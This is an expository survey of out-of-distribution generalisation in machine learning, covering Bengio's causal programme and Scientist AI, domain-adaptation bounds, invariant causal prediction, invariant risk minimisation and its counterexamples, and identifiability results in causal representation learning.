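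People's experience is also hard to compare with a training set. An adult driving abroad has years of experience with roads, signs and other drivers, so the new situation may be less novel than it looks. If people do well partly because their experience is so varied, that is as much a reason to use varied data as to build in structure. Even so, Bengio's programme doesn't depend on people being excellent at generalising out of distribution. If they do better than machines with similar experience, the way they think is still a reasonable source of ideas.

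### What the argument predicts

Several predictions follow from these premises:

- When familiar parts appear in new combinations, a network with suitable built-in structure should lose less accuracy than an ordinary network trained on the same data.
- After one mechanism changes, a model with the right causal structure should recover from fewer examples, and only a few of its modules should need to change.
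- The advantage of built-in structure should be largest when examples from the new distribution are scarce, and it should shrink as the training data grow.
- However much data and computing power ordinary networks receive, a substantial gap between them and people should remain.

The last prediction is the riskiest. If ordinary networks closed the gap, Bengio would have been wrong that scale is insufficient, although his proposed inductive biases might still reduce the amount of training data needed. A good score for a modular network would not by itself confirm the theory, because the network might do better for an unrelated reason, such as having more parameters. A proper test also has to check specialisation, the degree to which each module handles one distinct mechanism.

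### Bengio's views since 2023

In the blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, which cites work from 2023, Bengio and Hu granted that scaling seems to work really well but doubted that it would fix language models' factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. Part of their evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that had found tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

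The more lasting idea in the post is to separate a world model, which would hold knowledge about how things work, from an inference machine, which would use that knowledge to answer questions. The rules of Go, for example, are few and simple, but playing like a champion takes a very large network. Bengio and Hu want the world model to be compact, modular and causal, so that it generalises well from limited data. The inference machine can be as large as computing power allows, because it can train on an unlimited supply of artificial questions and check its answers against the world model. In a standard language model, one network does both jobs, which they thought might explain some of its failures in new situations.

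Since then, Bengio has turned mainly to AI safety. In April 2025 he gave a TED talk about the dangers of AI agents, and most of the 2026 articles and speeches listed on his website are also about safety. He now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on an alternative design called Scientist AI. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that AI systems can be built without hidden goals. That claim does not cover whether such systems would generalise well, although the design relies on some of his earlier ideas about generalisation.

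*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of Scientist AI as a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact, while most text appears only as a record that someone said something. The predictor has to explain why people made these statements, and one possible explanation is that they are true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating an initial preference for simple explanations on all the data.

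Bengio and colleagues again draw on the distinction between System 1 and System 2. They compare a single pass through a neural network to System 1, which they describe as fast but potentially "brittle out of distribution". A second component, the Explainer, corresponds to System 2. It proposes intermediate statements relevant to a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them to reach an answer. Similarly, someone unsure about a mathematical conjecture may become more confident after checking the steps of a possible proof. Bengio and colleagues intend the intermediate statements to make the predictor's answers more coherent and improve its generalisation.

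They don't prove that this will work on unfamiliar topics. They assume that true statements will usually provide the most compact causal explanations across many contexts, and that the compositional structure of language will help the predictor apply the distinction between facts and claims in new areas. They say that both assumptions need empirical testing. Their safety theorem also leaves out much of the OOD problem, because it measures safety against the Bayesian posterior instead of the real world. If the data contain too little information about a new hazard, even a perfect copy of the posterior could be wrong about it. The design allows the system to withhold an answer when it is too uncertain, which may help, but only if the system can detect its own uncertainty in unfamiliar cases.

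Bengio has also changed his mind, or at least shifted his emphasis, about where the structure should go. The earlier programme put much of it into the network's architecture. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast about global problems, that Scientist AI can use transformers or whatever other architecture works best. Its structure comes from how the data are labelled, the training objective and explanations written in ordinary language. He thinks breaking an argument into checkable steps could make the system both more capable and more honest than current models.

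When Bengio gave the interview in April 2026, he was still planning the experiments to test this. They were to include training small models (under about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and fine-tuning existing ones. Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically sound in practice and worry that it could arrive too late to matter.

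## What can be proved about invariant and causal predictors

A theorem can cover every shift of a certain kind, which no set of experiments can do. But it depends on assumptions about data that nobody has seen yet, and often nobody can check those assumptions in advance.

### A bound based on distance

One approach assumes that the new distribution is close to the old one. Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed it from 2006 onwards for domain adaptation, in which a learner has labelled data from a source distribution and must make predictions on a target distribution. For any rule h in the set of rules that the algorithm may choose from, they proved that

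target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D measures the distance between the source and target distributions. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the set, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. λ, the best joint error, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the set achieves.

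To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree at most D more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates gives the bound.

Either extra term can make the bound vacuous, meaning it only limits the error to 100% or more. In the example where everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, D is zero because the images don't change, but λ is 1 because every rule that was right before is wrong afterwards. In the yellow pixel example, D is 1 because the two rules that fit the training photographs disagree on every new one. Aaronson and colleagues argue that the distance D is almost never small enough in the cases people care about.

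The learner can estimate D from unlabelled target inputs, but estimating λ requires target labels, which the learner usually lacks. The causal approach drops the assumption that the distributions are close. It allows very large changes, as long as they leave certain mechanisms unchanged.

### Finding causes by comparing environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. The method uses data on a target Y and a list of other variables, measured in several environments. Its main assumption is that some subset of these variables predicts Y by the same linear formula in every environment, with noise that is independent of the subset and has the same distribution everywhere. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form such a subset if the environments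 differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. Researchers don't need to know which variables the interventions affected.

The method then has three steps:

- For every possible subset of the variables, test whether the formula and the noise are the same in all environments.
- Discard the subsets that fail.
- Report only the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

Consider a small example in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

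Y = X1 + noise with variance 1
X2 = Y + noise with variance v

Suppose that v is 0.1 in one environment and 1 in another, and that X1 also varies more in the second. The best formula using both variables gives X2 a weight of 1/(1 + v), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so the method rejects the subset containing both. It also rejects X2 alone. It rejects the empty subset, which predicts the same value for everyone, because Y varies more in the second environment. The subset containing only X1 is the only one left, so the method correctly reports X1 as a cause.

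If X1 had varied equally in both environments, Y would have had the same distribution in both. The empty subset would then have passed the test, and the method would have reported no variables. The method is deliberately cautious. At a 5% significance level, it has at least a 95% chance of reporting no variable outside the true subset. This is because the test wrongly rejects the true subset at most 5% of the time, and whenever the true subset passes, the variables common to all passing subsets must lie inside it. The method is not guaranteed to find every cause, or even one. With a single environment it finds none, however much data there is.

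Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists switched off individual genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in untreated cells. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. This makes YPL273W a plausible cause, although failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

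Some failures seen in hospitals violate these assumptions. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, the mechanism that produces the label has changed, and even the true causes may not predict it in the same way. The basic method also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both Y and its measured causes. The computation it needs grows quickly with the number of variables, since 30 variables have more than a billion subsets.

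### The best predictor against the worst case

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a result about predicting well, which is a different goal from finding causes. If we know an invariant subset of the predictors, and its relation to Y also holds in the test environment, then predicting from that subset alone gives the smallest possible worst-case squared error over all test distributions that preserve the relation.

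In the linear case, the invariant predictor's error equals the variance of the noise in Y, whatever happens to the other variables. In one possible test distribution, all the other variables are pure noise, unrelated to Y. No predictor can do better there than the invariant one, so none can have a lower worst-case error.

The example with X1 and X2 shows how much accuracy we can give up for this protection. When the noise variance of X2 is v = 0.1 in training, the best predictor using both variables is (X1 + 10·X2)/11, with a squared error of 0.09. The causal predictor, which uses X1 alone, has an error of 1. If the noise variance then changes to v′, the error of the predictor using both variables becomes (0.01 + v′)/1.21, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. The last column of the table gives the error after retraining on plentiful data from the new distribution.

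| New noise variance v′ | Both variables, old weights | X1 alone | Both variables, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 1 | 0.80 |

The noise has to become twelve times as large before the causal predictor does as well as the one that uses X2. Under milder shifts its error is larger, often much larger, because it ignores X2, a very informative symptom. Under larger shifts its error is smaller, and the gap has no upper limit because the error of any predictor that gives X2 some weight can grow without bound. But even at v′ = 4, a predictor retrained on both variables has a smaller error than the causal predictor. The causal predictor is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about the coming shift, though it isn't the best choice for any particular shift.

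Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also studied average performance, in a model where Y affects another variable with a strength that varies randomly between environments. If the strength is zero on average, the invariant predictor is at least as good on average as one trained on the pooled data. If the average strength isn't zero, they prove this only when the strength varies enough between environments. A variable that Y always affects in the same direction may therefore be worth using as a predictor, even if the strength of the effect varies somewhat.

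So, after testing subsets of variables much as invariant causal prediction does, their practical method picks the surviving subset that predicts best on held-back data, whether or not its members are causes. When all the training environments are identical, this method uses every variable, whereas invariant causal prediction uses none.

Neither method can confirm from the training data that the invariance will hold in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that no nontrivial guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type.

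### What a few labelled examples can settle

If the better predictor depends on the size of the shift, a few labelled examples from the new environment might show which one to use. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many are needed. They assume plenty of labelled source data, a small labelled target sample and a list of candidate predictors, each trained on the source data with a different subset of the variables.

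In their example, Y has two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4, and every noise term has variance 1. In the target environment, X1, X2 and X3 each undergo a shift of size t, while the mechanism behind X4 stays the same. Predicting from the two causes gives an error of 1 for any t. Adding X4 reduces the error to 1/2, also for any t, so the causes alone aren't the best invariant subset. Using all four variables gives an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is below 1/2 until t reaches about 1.22.

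This example also shows that invariant causal prediction can be a poor way to choose predictors. If two source environments differ only in X1, the method returns only X1. This output is correct because X1 is a cause, but a predictor based on X1 alone fails when X2 shifts.

The number of target examples needed to choose between two candidates depends on the margin Δ, the difference between their target errors. Kostin and colleagues prove that a number proportional to 1/Δ is enough under suitable conditions, and that with substantially fewer examples, no learning algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ. At t = 3, the predictor using all four variables has an error of 1.33, compared with 0.5 for the stable subset. This margin is wide, so relatively few examples are needed to identify the better predictor. Near t = 1.22, the two are almost impossible to tell apart, but choosing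 the wrong one adds very little error.

A good list of candidates can greatly reduce the number of target examples needed. An ordinary linear regression with d variables, trained only on target data, needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to get within ε of the best possible error. If the list contains a good candidate and the margins are wide, a number roughly proportional to d is enough, however small ε is. Kostin and colleagues' algorithm also protects against bad candidates by first discarding those that differ too much from a model trained on the target sample alone.

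The result covers linear models with bounded variables, and it requires the source inputs to vary in all the directions that matter on the target. Its constants are too loose for working out how many patients a hospital should label. The main theorem applies to any list of candidates, whether or not causal knowledge was used to choose them. Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list without removing the good candidates, but it can be hard to obtain. In an experiment with gene-expression data, the invariance tests rejected every subset, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 possible subsets as their list.

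### Learning the invariant features

All these methods need a list of meaningful variables, which an image doesn't provide. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn suitable features from raw inputs. They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. Training then solves the following problem:

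minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss, a measure of error, in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. For common losses, the constraint requires the average label for given feature values to be the same in every environment where those values occur. In the coloured digits, shape satisfies this constraint and colour violates it.

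The exact problem is very hard to solve, because the constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the classifier with multiplication by a single number w, fixed at 1, and turns the constraint into a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(φ) + c · (slope of Rₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)²] over φ

The function φ is now the whole network. The slope shows whether making all its outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in environment e. If the current scale is best in every environment, every slope is zero. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and c = 0 gives ordinary ERM.

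### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when this objective finds the right features. In its model, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Environmental features also carry information about the label, but the strength and direction of their relation to it depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each training environment.

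If the mixture and the representation are both linear, exact IRM succeeds when there are more training environments than environmental features, except in some degenerate cases. With the same number of environments or fewer, the best solution generally uses environmental features.

The proof constructs a combination of unstable features that looks stable. For example, suppose two environmental features have noise of variance 1. For the label +1, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. For the label −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature changes between the environments, but their sum averages 3 for +1 and −3 for −1 in both, so the same classifier is best in both. IRM will therefore treat the sum as invariant and use it because it improves the predictions. In a new environment where the averages for +1 are −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label.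 Training on this environment as well would have shown that the sum is not invariant. Each new environment rules out roughly one such combination, which is why there must be more environments than environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images and other complex data to have far more environmental features than environments.

For nonlinear networks the result is worse. When there are many environmental features, the examples from each environment form a cluster. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside these clusters and all the features everywhere else. A network using this representation matches the ideal predictor on almost all the training data and has an extremely small penalty. But examples from a sufficiently different environment fall outside the clusters, where the network behaves like one trained with ERM.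 If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the network is wrong almost every time.

This proves that a low penalty doesn't guarantee good generalisation, but not that training would ever find such a strange representation. That depends on the network's inductive bias. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also needs training environments that barely overlap.

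### A flaw in the practical penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem that persists with more environments of the same kind or with unlimited data. They reduced the coloured digits to two clues, shape and colour, each pointing to the label +1 or −1. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error for three predictors: ERM, exact IRM and the version that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty becomes very strong. Always predicting zero would score 0.5.

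| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 with a very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM behaves as intended, but the practical version depends on colour even more than ERM does. Let a be the output when both clues point to +1, and b the output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. By symmetry, the outputs in the two opposite cases are −a and −b. The slope is zero in both training environments only if a = b, which means that colour has no influence, or if a + b = 1.25. An example of the second case is a = 0.96 and b = 0.29. These outputs depend heavily on colour, yet their slope is zero however often colour is wrong. They also have a lower training loss than the outputs that ignore colour, so training selects them. It would still do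 so if we added any number of environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time.

Exact IRM rules out this solution because its classifier can do more than rescale 0.96 and 0.29. It can replace them with any other two numbers, and the best replacements differ between environments. The simplification that made IRM practical limits the classifier to rescaling, which removes part of the constraint.

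The practical damage in this example is limited because all three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digits coloured with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, and on the original coloured digits it did clearly better. The counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the penalty usually does harm.

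Even exact IRM also has trouble with finite samples, because random variation makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, and an exact constraint will then usually rule out every useful predictor. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues changed the clues' error rates by at most half a percentage point, and the only remaining solution was to predict zero for everything. A weaker penalty can tolerate such variation, but they knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

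### Relying on few features

Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, from March 2026, needs only one training environment. Suppose that the true rule depends on at most k of n features, and that the learner considers only rules of this kind. The number of training examples required is then roughly proportional to

(d + k·log n)/ε

where ε is the permitted error and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules on k features are. The term k·log n is the cost of not knowing which features matter, and it grows slowly. For k = 10, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it. With enough examples, every such rule that fits the training data is very likely to have an error of at most ε. This holds for the training distribution and for any new distribution that matches it on the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses.

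The proof relies on the fact that whether two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, so does the rate of disagreement. The theorem therefore avoids the vacuous distance in the yellow-pixel example.

The theorem helps much less with the cow on the beach. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the rule "cow if the ground is green" fits the data with a single feature, so a preference for few features doesn't exclude it. If the learner picks this rule, the theorem no longer applies, because a cow's shape never appeared with a sandy background in training. The guarantee therefore covers changes in features the learner already ignores, but it doesn't ensure that the learner ignores the right ones.

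Sparsity also depends on how one describes the input. A cow's shape involves thousands of pixels, so a rule can be simple in terms of objects but complicated in terms of pixels. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, although the data required can then grow in proportion to n. A further version allows noisy labels and labels whose relation to the features changes, but its error bound includes λ, the best joint error from domain adaptation. None of these versions shows that ordinary neural network training finds a sparse rule.

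### Must a robust agent know the causes?

Causal assumptions can make a predictor robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model, whatever its inductive biases and however it was trained. They consider an agent that observes some variables, is told which intervention has changed the environment, and makes a decision. It receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule.

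A "local" intervention sets or transforms a variable's value without reference to the other variables. If the agent has zero regret under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments that would almost never arise by chance.

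The proof uses an agent's decisions to measure probabilities. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit, and we want to know the probability q that the lamp lights when someone turns on a switch. We tell the agent that the lamp has been forced off with probability p, and that otherwise someone has turned on the switch. The chance that the lamp is lit is then (1 − p)·q, and the best bet changes from "lit" to "unlit" when this falls to one half. If the agent changes its bet at p = 0.375, q must be 0.8. Repeating the test with the switch turned off shows whether the switch has any effect. Richens and Everitt recover the whole model from the values of p at which the agent changes its bet in many such tests.

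An agent with small regret yields an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is provably enough to find good decisions after a known intervention. In the earlier example, an agent that knows the causal structure and learns that the noise variance of X2 has risen to 4 can reduce its weight on X2 from 0.91 to 0.2. Its error is then 0.80, compared with 1 for the predictor that never uses X2. A causal model can therefore be more useful than an invariant predictor if the agent knows what has changed.

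The theorem also limits what we can learn from training data. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from one hospital's labelled records whether a disease causes a cough or the cough causes the disease. So no algorithm can use those records alone to guarantee good decisions under all shifts in both variables. Unlabelled data from the new environments can sometimes show which variable causes the other.

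These results support Goyal and Bengio's view that causal knowledge matters for OOD generalisation, but they don't show that designers must build causal structure into a network. An ordinary network that became robust enough would also have learned the causal model. The results don't show that any existing system is that robust, either. The theorem requires good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, and an agent that handles only some shifts may have learned only part of the model. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment that determines its utility, such as steering a robot, although Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended to such tasks. An observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions, but the network might store it as distinct variables and links or spread it across its parameters in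 a form that nobody can read.

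## What can be proved about learning hidden causes and recombining parts

Invariant causal prediction and similar methods start from a list of meaningful variables, which a photograph doesn't provide. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a paper Bengio co-wrote, describe the harder task of discovering the causal variables themselves. They call it causal representation learning and set it up as follows:

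X = G(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)
Sᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Sᵢ, Uᵢ)

X is what the learner observes, such as an image. The hidden variables S₁ to Sₙ might be the positions of objects and the colour of the light, and the unknown function G turns them into pixels. Each fᵢ is a causal mechanism, and the Uᵢ are independent noise terms. The learner has to work out the hidden variables and their causal links from X alone.

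Schölkopf and colleagues hope to recognise the right variables by how they change. Like Goyal and Bengio, they assume that a small change in distribution usually affects only a few mechanisms. When a finger pushes a cube, many pixels change, but little else in the scene changes besides the positions of the finger and the cube. A representation in which such changes are small and local is therefore a better candidate than one in which everything changes. They concede that there is no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and that the right level of detail depends on the task.

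### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Hidden variables are identifiable if any two models that fit the data perfectly must agree on them, apart from harmless differences. Differences in order and scale are usually harmless, since no image can show whether an object's position should be listed first or measured in centimetres.

Suppose that two independent hidden variables, Z₁ for size and Z₂ for brightness, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

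A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

A and B are also independent, with the same distribution, and anyone who knows them can calculate Z₁ and Z₂. A model that generates images from A and B can therefore produce exactly the same images, equally often, as one that uses size and brightness. This means we cannot tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, which pair is the real one, even though changing A alone changes both size and brightness.

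Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any two or more independent continuous variables. The theorem applies only to learners that make no further assumptions, so a suitable inductive bias could still work on real images. To look for one, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that models with better-separated factors needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

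Causal links add another ambiguity, described in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023). If S₂ = S₁ + U₂, a model can use S₁ and the noise U₂ as its hidden variables instead of S₁ and S₂, and generate the same images with no causal link between them.

### What interventions reveal

Data from a second environment can distinguish between the two descriptions. Suppose the variance of size rises to 4 there, while brightness varies as before. This changes only one number in the description that uses size and brightness, but in the one that uses A and B, both variances rise to 2.5 and the two variables become correlated. A learner that assumes each new environment changes only one mechanism can therefore reject A and B.

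Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this idea in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. They assume linear causal links with Gaussian noise, but G can be almost any smooth function that never gives two different states the same image. The learner needs one ordinary dataset and, for each hidden variable, another dataset collected after an intervention on that variable. It doesn't need to know which intervention affected which variable. If every intervention is "perfect", meaning it cuts the variable off from its usual causes, the data determine all the hidden variables and the causal graph, up to order and scale. Fewer interventions are not enough under these assumptions. If the interventions only weaken or alter the influence of the usual causes, the learner can generally recover which variables lie upstream of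 which, but not the variables themselves.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption of linear links and Gaussian noise. For two hidden variables, an ordinary dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, except in finely tuned cases. For more variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each, and the learner must know how many hidden variables there are and which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. Recovering only the graph can take fewer interventions. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough, even if the learner doesn't know how many hidden variables exist.

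Perfect interventions on one variable at a time are often unrealistic. In genetics, for example, RNA interference typically changes a gene's activity without cutting it off from everything that regulates it. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows imperfect interventions, including unknown ones that affect several variables at once, but it restricts the form of the mechanisms and requires many environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Even three hidden variables in a simple causal chain require more than nine environments. Under these conditions, the learner recovers the whole graph, although some variables may remain mixed with some of their causes.

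Partial recovery can still be useful. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a weaker standard that requires a learner to separate blocks of variables, but not the variables within each block. For example, the learner might mix up an object's size and distance but keep both separate from the lighting.

Structural assumptions can sometimes replace interventions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that a single distribution of text can determine a hierarchy of hidden discrete concepts, except for their names, if the hierarchy meets certain conditions. The proof first uses patterns of statistical dependence to find which observed variables share a hidden concept, then identifies the higher-level concepts one level at a time.

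Most of these theorems describe what a learner could recover from unlimited data. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves a result of this kind for the linear case, requiring at least as many environments as hidden variables, and notes that much of the field also assumes unlimited data. Simulations suggest that finite data can be enough in simple cases. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), another paper Bengio co-wrote, one intervention per hidden variable led to almost perfect recovery on simulated data. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a method that recovered the exact causal graph of four yes-or-no variables from 10,000 generated images of balls and a seesaw.

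### Speed of adaptation as a clue

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a different way to learn from changes in distribution. They conjectured that a model with the right causal structure adapts fastest, so a learner could find that structure by measuring how fast models adapt.

Suppose A causes B and each has ten possible values. A causal model stores the probabilities of A and, for each value of A, the probabilities of B. Because each set of ten probabilities adds up to one, the model has 9 + 10 × 9 = 99 free parameters. A reversed model stores the probabilities of B and, for each value of B, the probabilities of A, so it also has 99 free parameters. Both models can represent any joint distribution of A and B, so they perform equally well on data from the training distribution.

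If an intervention changes the probabilities of A but not the mechanism by which A affects B, the causal model has to relearn only the 9 numbers for A. The reversed model has to relearn up to 99 numbers, because the probabilities of B change and so, in general, do those of A given each value of B. The causal model should therefore adapt much faster.

To turn this into a training objective, Bengio and colleagues let p be the learner's current probability that A causes B. Both models then adapt to a few examples from the changed distribution, predicting each example before learning from it. If L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that the causal and reversed models assign to the whole sequence, the learner adjusts p to reduce

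−log[p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂]

Each step moves p towards the probability that Bayes' rule gives. For example, if p is 0.5 and L₁ is three times L₂, p moves towards 0.75.

In 10,000 simulated runs with ten-valued variables, the causal model usually adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually performed equally well. In a separate experiment, p approached 1 within 500 rounds of adaptation, whether the variables had ten values or a hundred. Bengio and colleagues also tested a case with hidden variables, where the learner received two mixtures of A and B produced by a rotation through an unknown angle. It found a correct angle and causal direction together. They note that this is the simplest possible version of the problem, since the learner had to find only one number to undo the mixing.

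All these interventions changed the cause. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) also studied interventions on the effect. They found a gap in the counting argument, because standard bounds for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not how many have to change. For two variables with K values each, they proved that after an intervention on the cause, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal one, so the original conclusion holds in this case.

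The result can reverse after an intervention on the effect, such as setting B at random regardless of A. The causal model stores a separate distribution of B for each of the K values of A, so it has to move all K to the new distribution. The reversed model stores the distribution of B only once. It also has to unlearn the link between A and B, but the amount of change this requires doesn't depend on the new distribution. If the new distribution is far enough from the old ones, the reversed model has to change less overall.

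The table shows which model adapted faster in Le Priol and colleagues' simulations. The discrete variables had 20 values each.

| Simulated variables | Intervention on the cause | Intervention on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete, all probability tables equally likely | Causal model, clearly | Reversed model |
| Discrete, few likely effects for each cause | Causal model, slightly | Neither consistently |
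| Normally distributed | Causal model, slightly | Neither |

In the first row, the causal model's advantage under one intervention was larger than its disadvantage under the other, so it still adapted faster on average when the two were equally common. Adaptation speed is therefore some evidence of causal direction, but a learner that doesn't know what changed could draw the wrong conclusion from it. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) also found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models. However, the updates were concentrated in the modules for the mechanisms that had changed, as Bengio's programme predicts.

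### A test on real images

Simulated data usually satisfy a method's assumptions because the method's designers generated the data to fit them. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The hidden causes were the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they knew the right answers. A network trained with labels could recover all five from new images, which shows that the images contained the necessary information.

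They tried three methods, and none consistently recovered the causes. They gave one of these, the method of Buchholz and colleagues, 10,000 images from each of six environments. The average correlation between the recovered and true variables was 0.29 on these real images and 0.89 on simulated images made with the same settings, where 1 would be perfect. The main difference was that the real images contained noise from the flickering lamp and the camera sensor. Buchholz and colleagues' theory allows for independent noise added to the image, but the noise in the tunnel also depended on the filter angles.

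The second method compares different measurements of the same scene to find what they have in common. It recovered the lamp's colour from the camera and light sensors, but failed to recover a filter's angle from the camera and a sensor that measured the angle almost directly. The third method uses sequences of images and information about which variable changed at each step. It did badly on both real and simulated data, so real-world noise cannot fully explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out problems with the network designs or the amount of data. They argue that the field now needs better implementations at least as much as weaker assumptions.

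This experiment tests only assumptions about G, the process that turns causes into images, because the researchers had programmed the causal links between the settings. The assumptions are much harder to check outside a laboratory, because confirming that an intervention changed exactly one hidden variable requires already knowing the hidden variables. *CausalVerse* (2025) describes a dilemma between realistic data and precise evaluation, and uses detailed simulations whose true causes are known. These are harder tests than most earlier simulations, but they can't show whether real environments satisfy the theorems' assumptions. A failure on the light tunnel is more informative than a success, because a method that can't handle such a simple system is unlikely to handle street scenes.

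### When success on seen combinations carries over

A network that recovers the hidden variables perfectly may still fail on new combinations of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorems, for example, assume that every combination of values is possible in every environment. A guarantee for combinations that never occur in training needs an assumption about how the parts combine.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) studies models that generate an image by adding up separate contributions:

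image = g₁(part 1) + g₂(part 2) + …

Placing a lamp or a vase on the left and a cat or a dog on the right gives four possible scenes. If an additive model reproduces the other three correctly, its scene with the vase and the dog must equal vase-and-cat plus lamp-and-dog minus lamp-and-cat, pixel by pixel. With five places and ten possible objects in each, there are 100,000 scenes, but 46 well-chosen ones determine all the others. An unrestricted network could fit the same 46 scenes and produce any images for the rest. The paper's experiments confirm that the additive restriction was crucial.

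The guarantee holds only if real images also combine their parts in this way. They don't when one object hides another, because the pixels then show only the object in front. Colour and shape don't simply add up either. The result also concerns generating images. To recognise the objects in an unfamiliar scene, a network must also be able to reverse the generating process for that scene.

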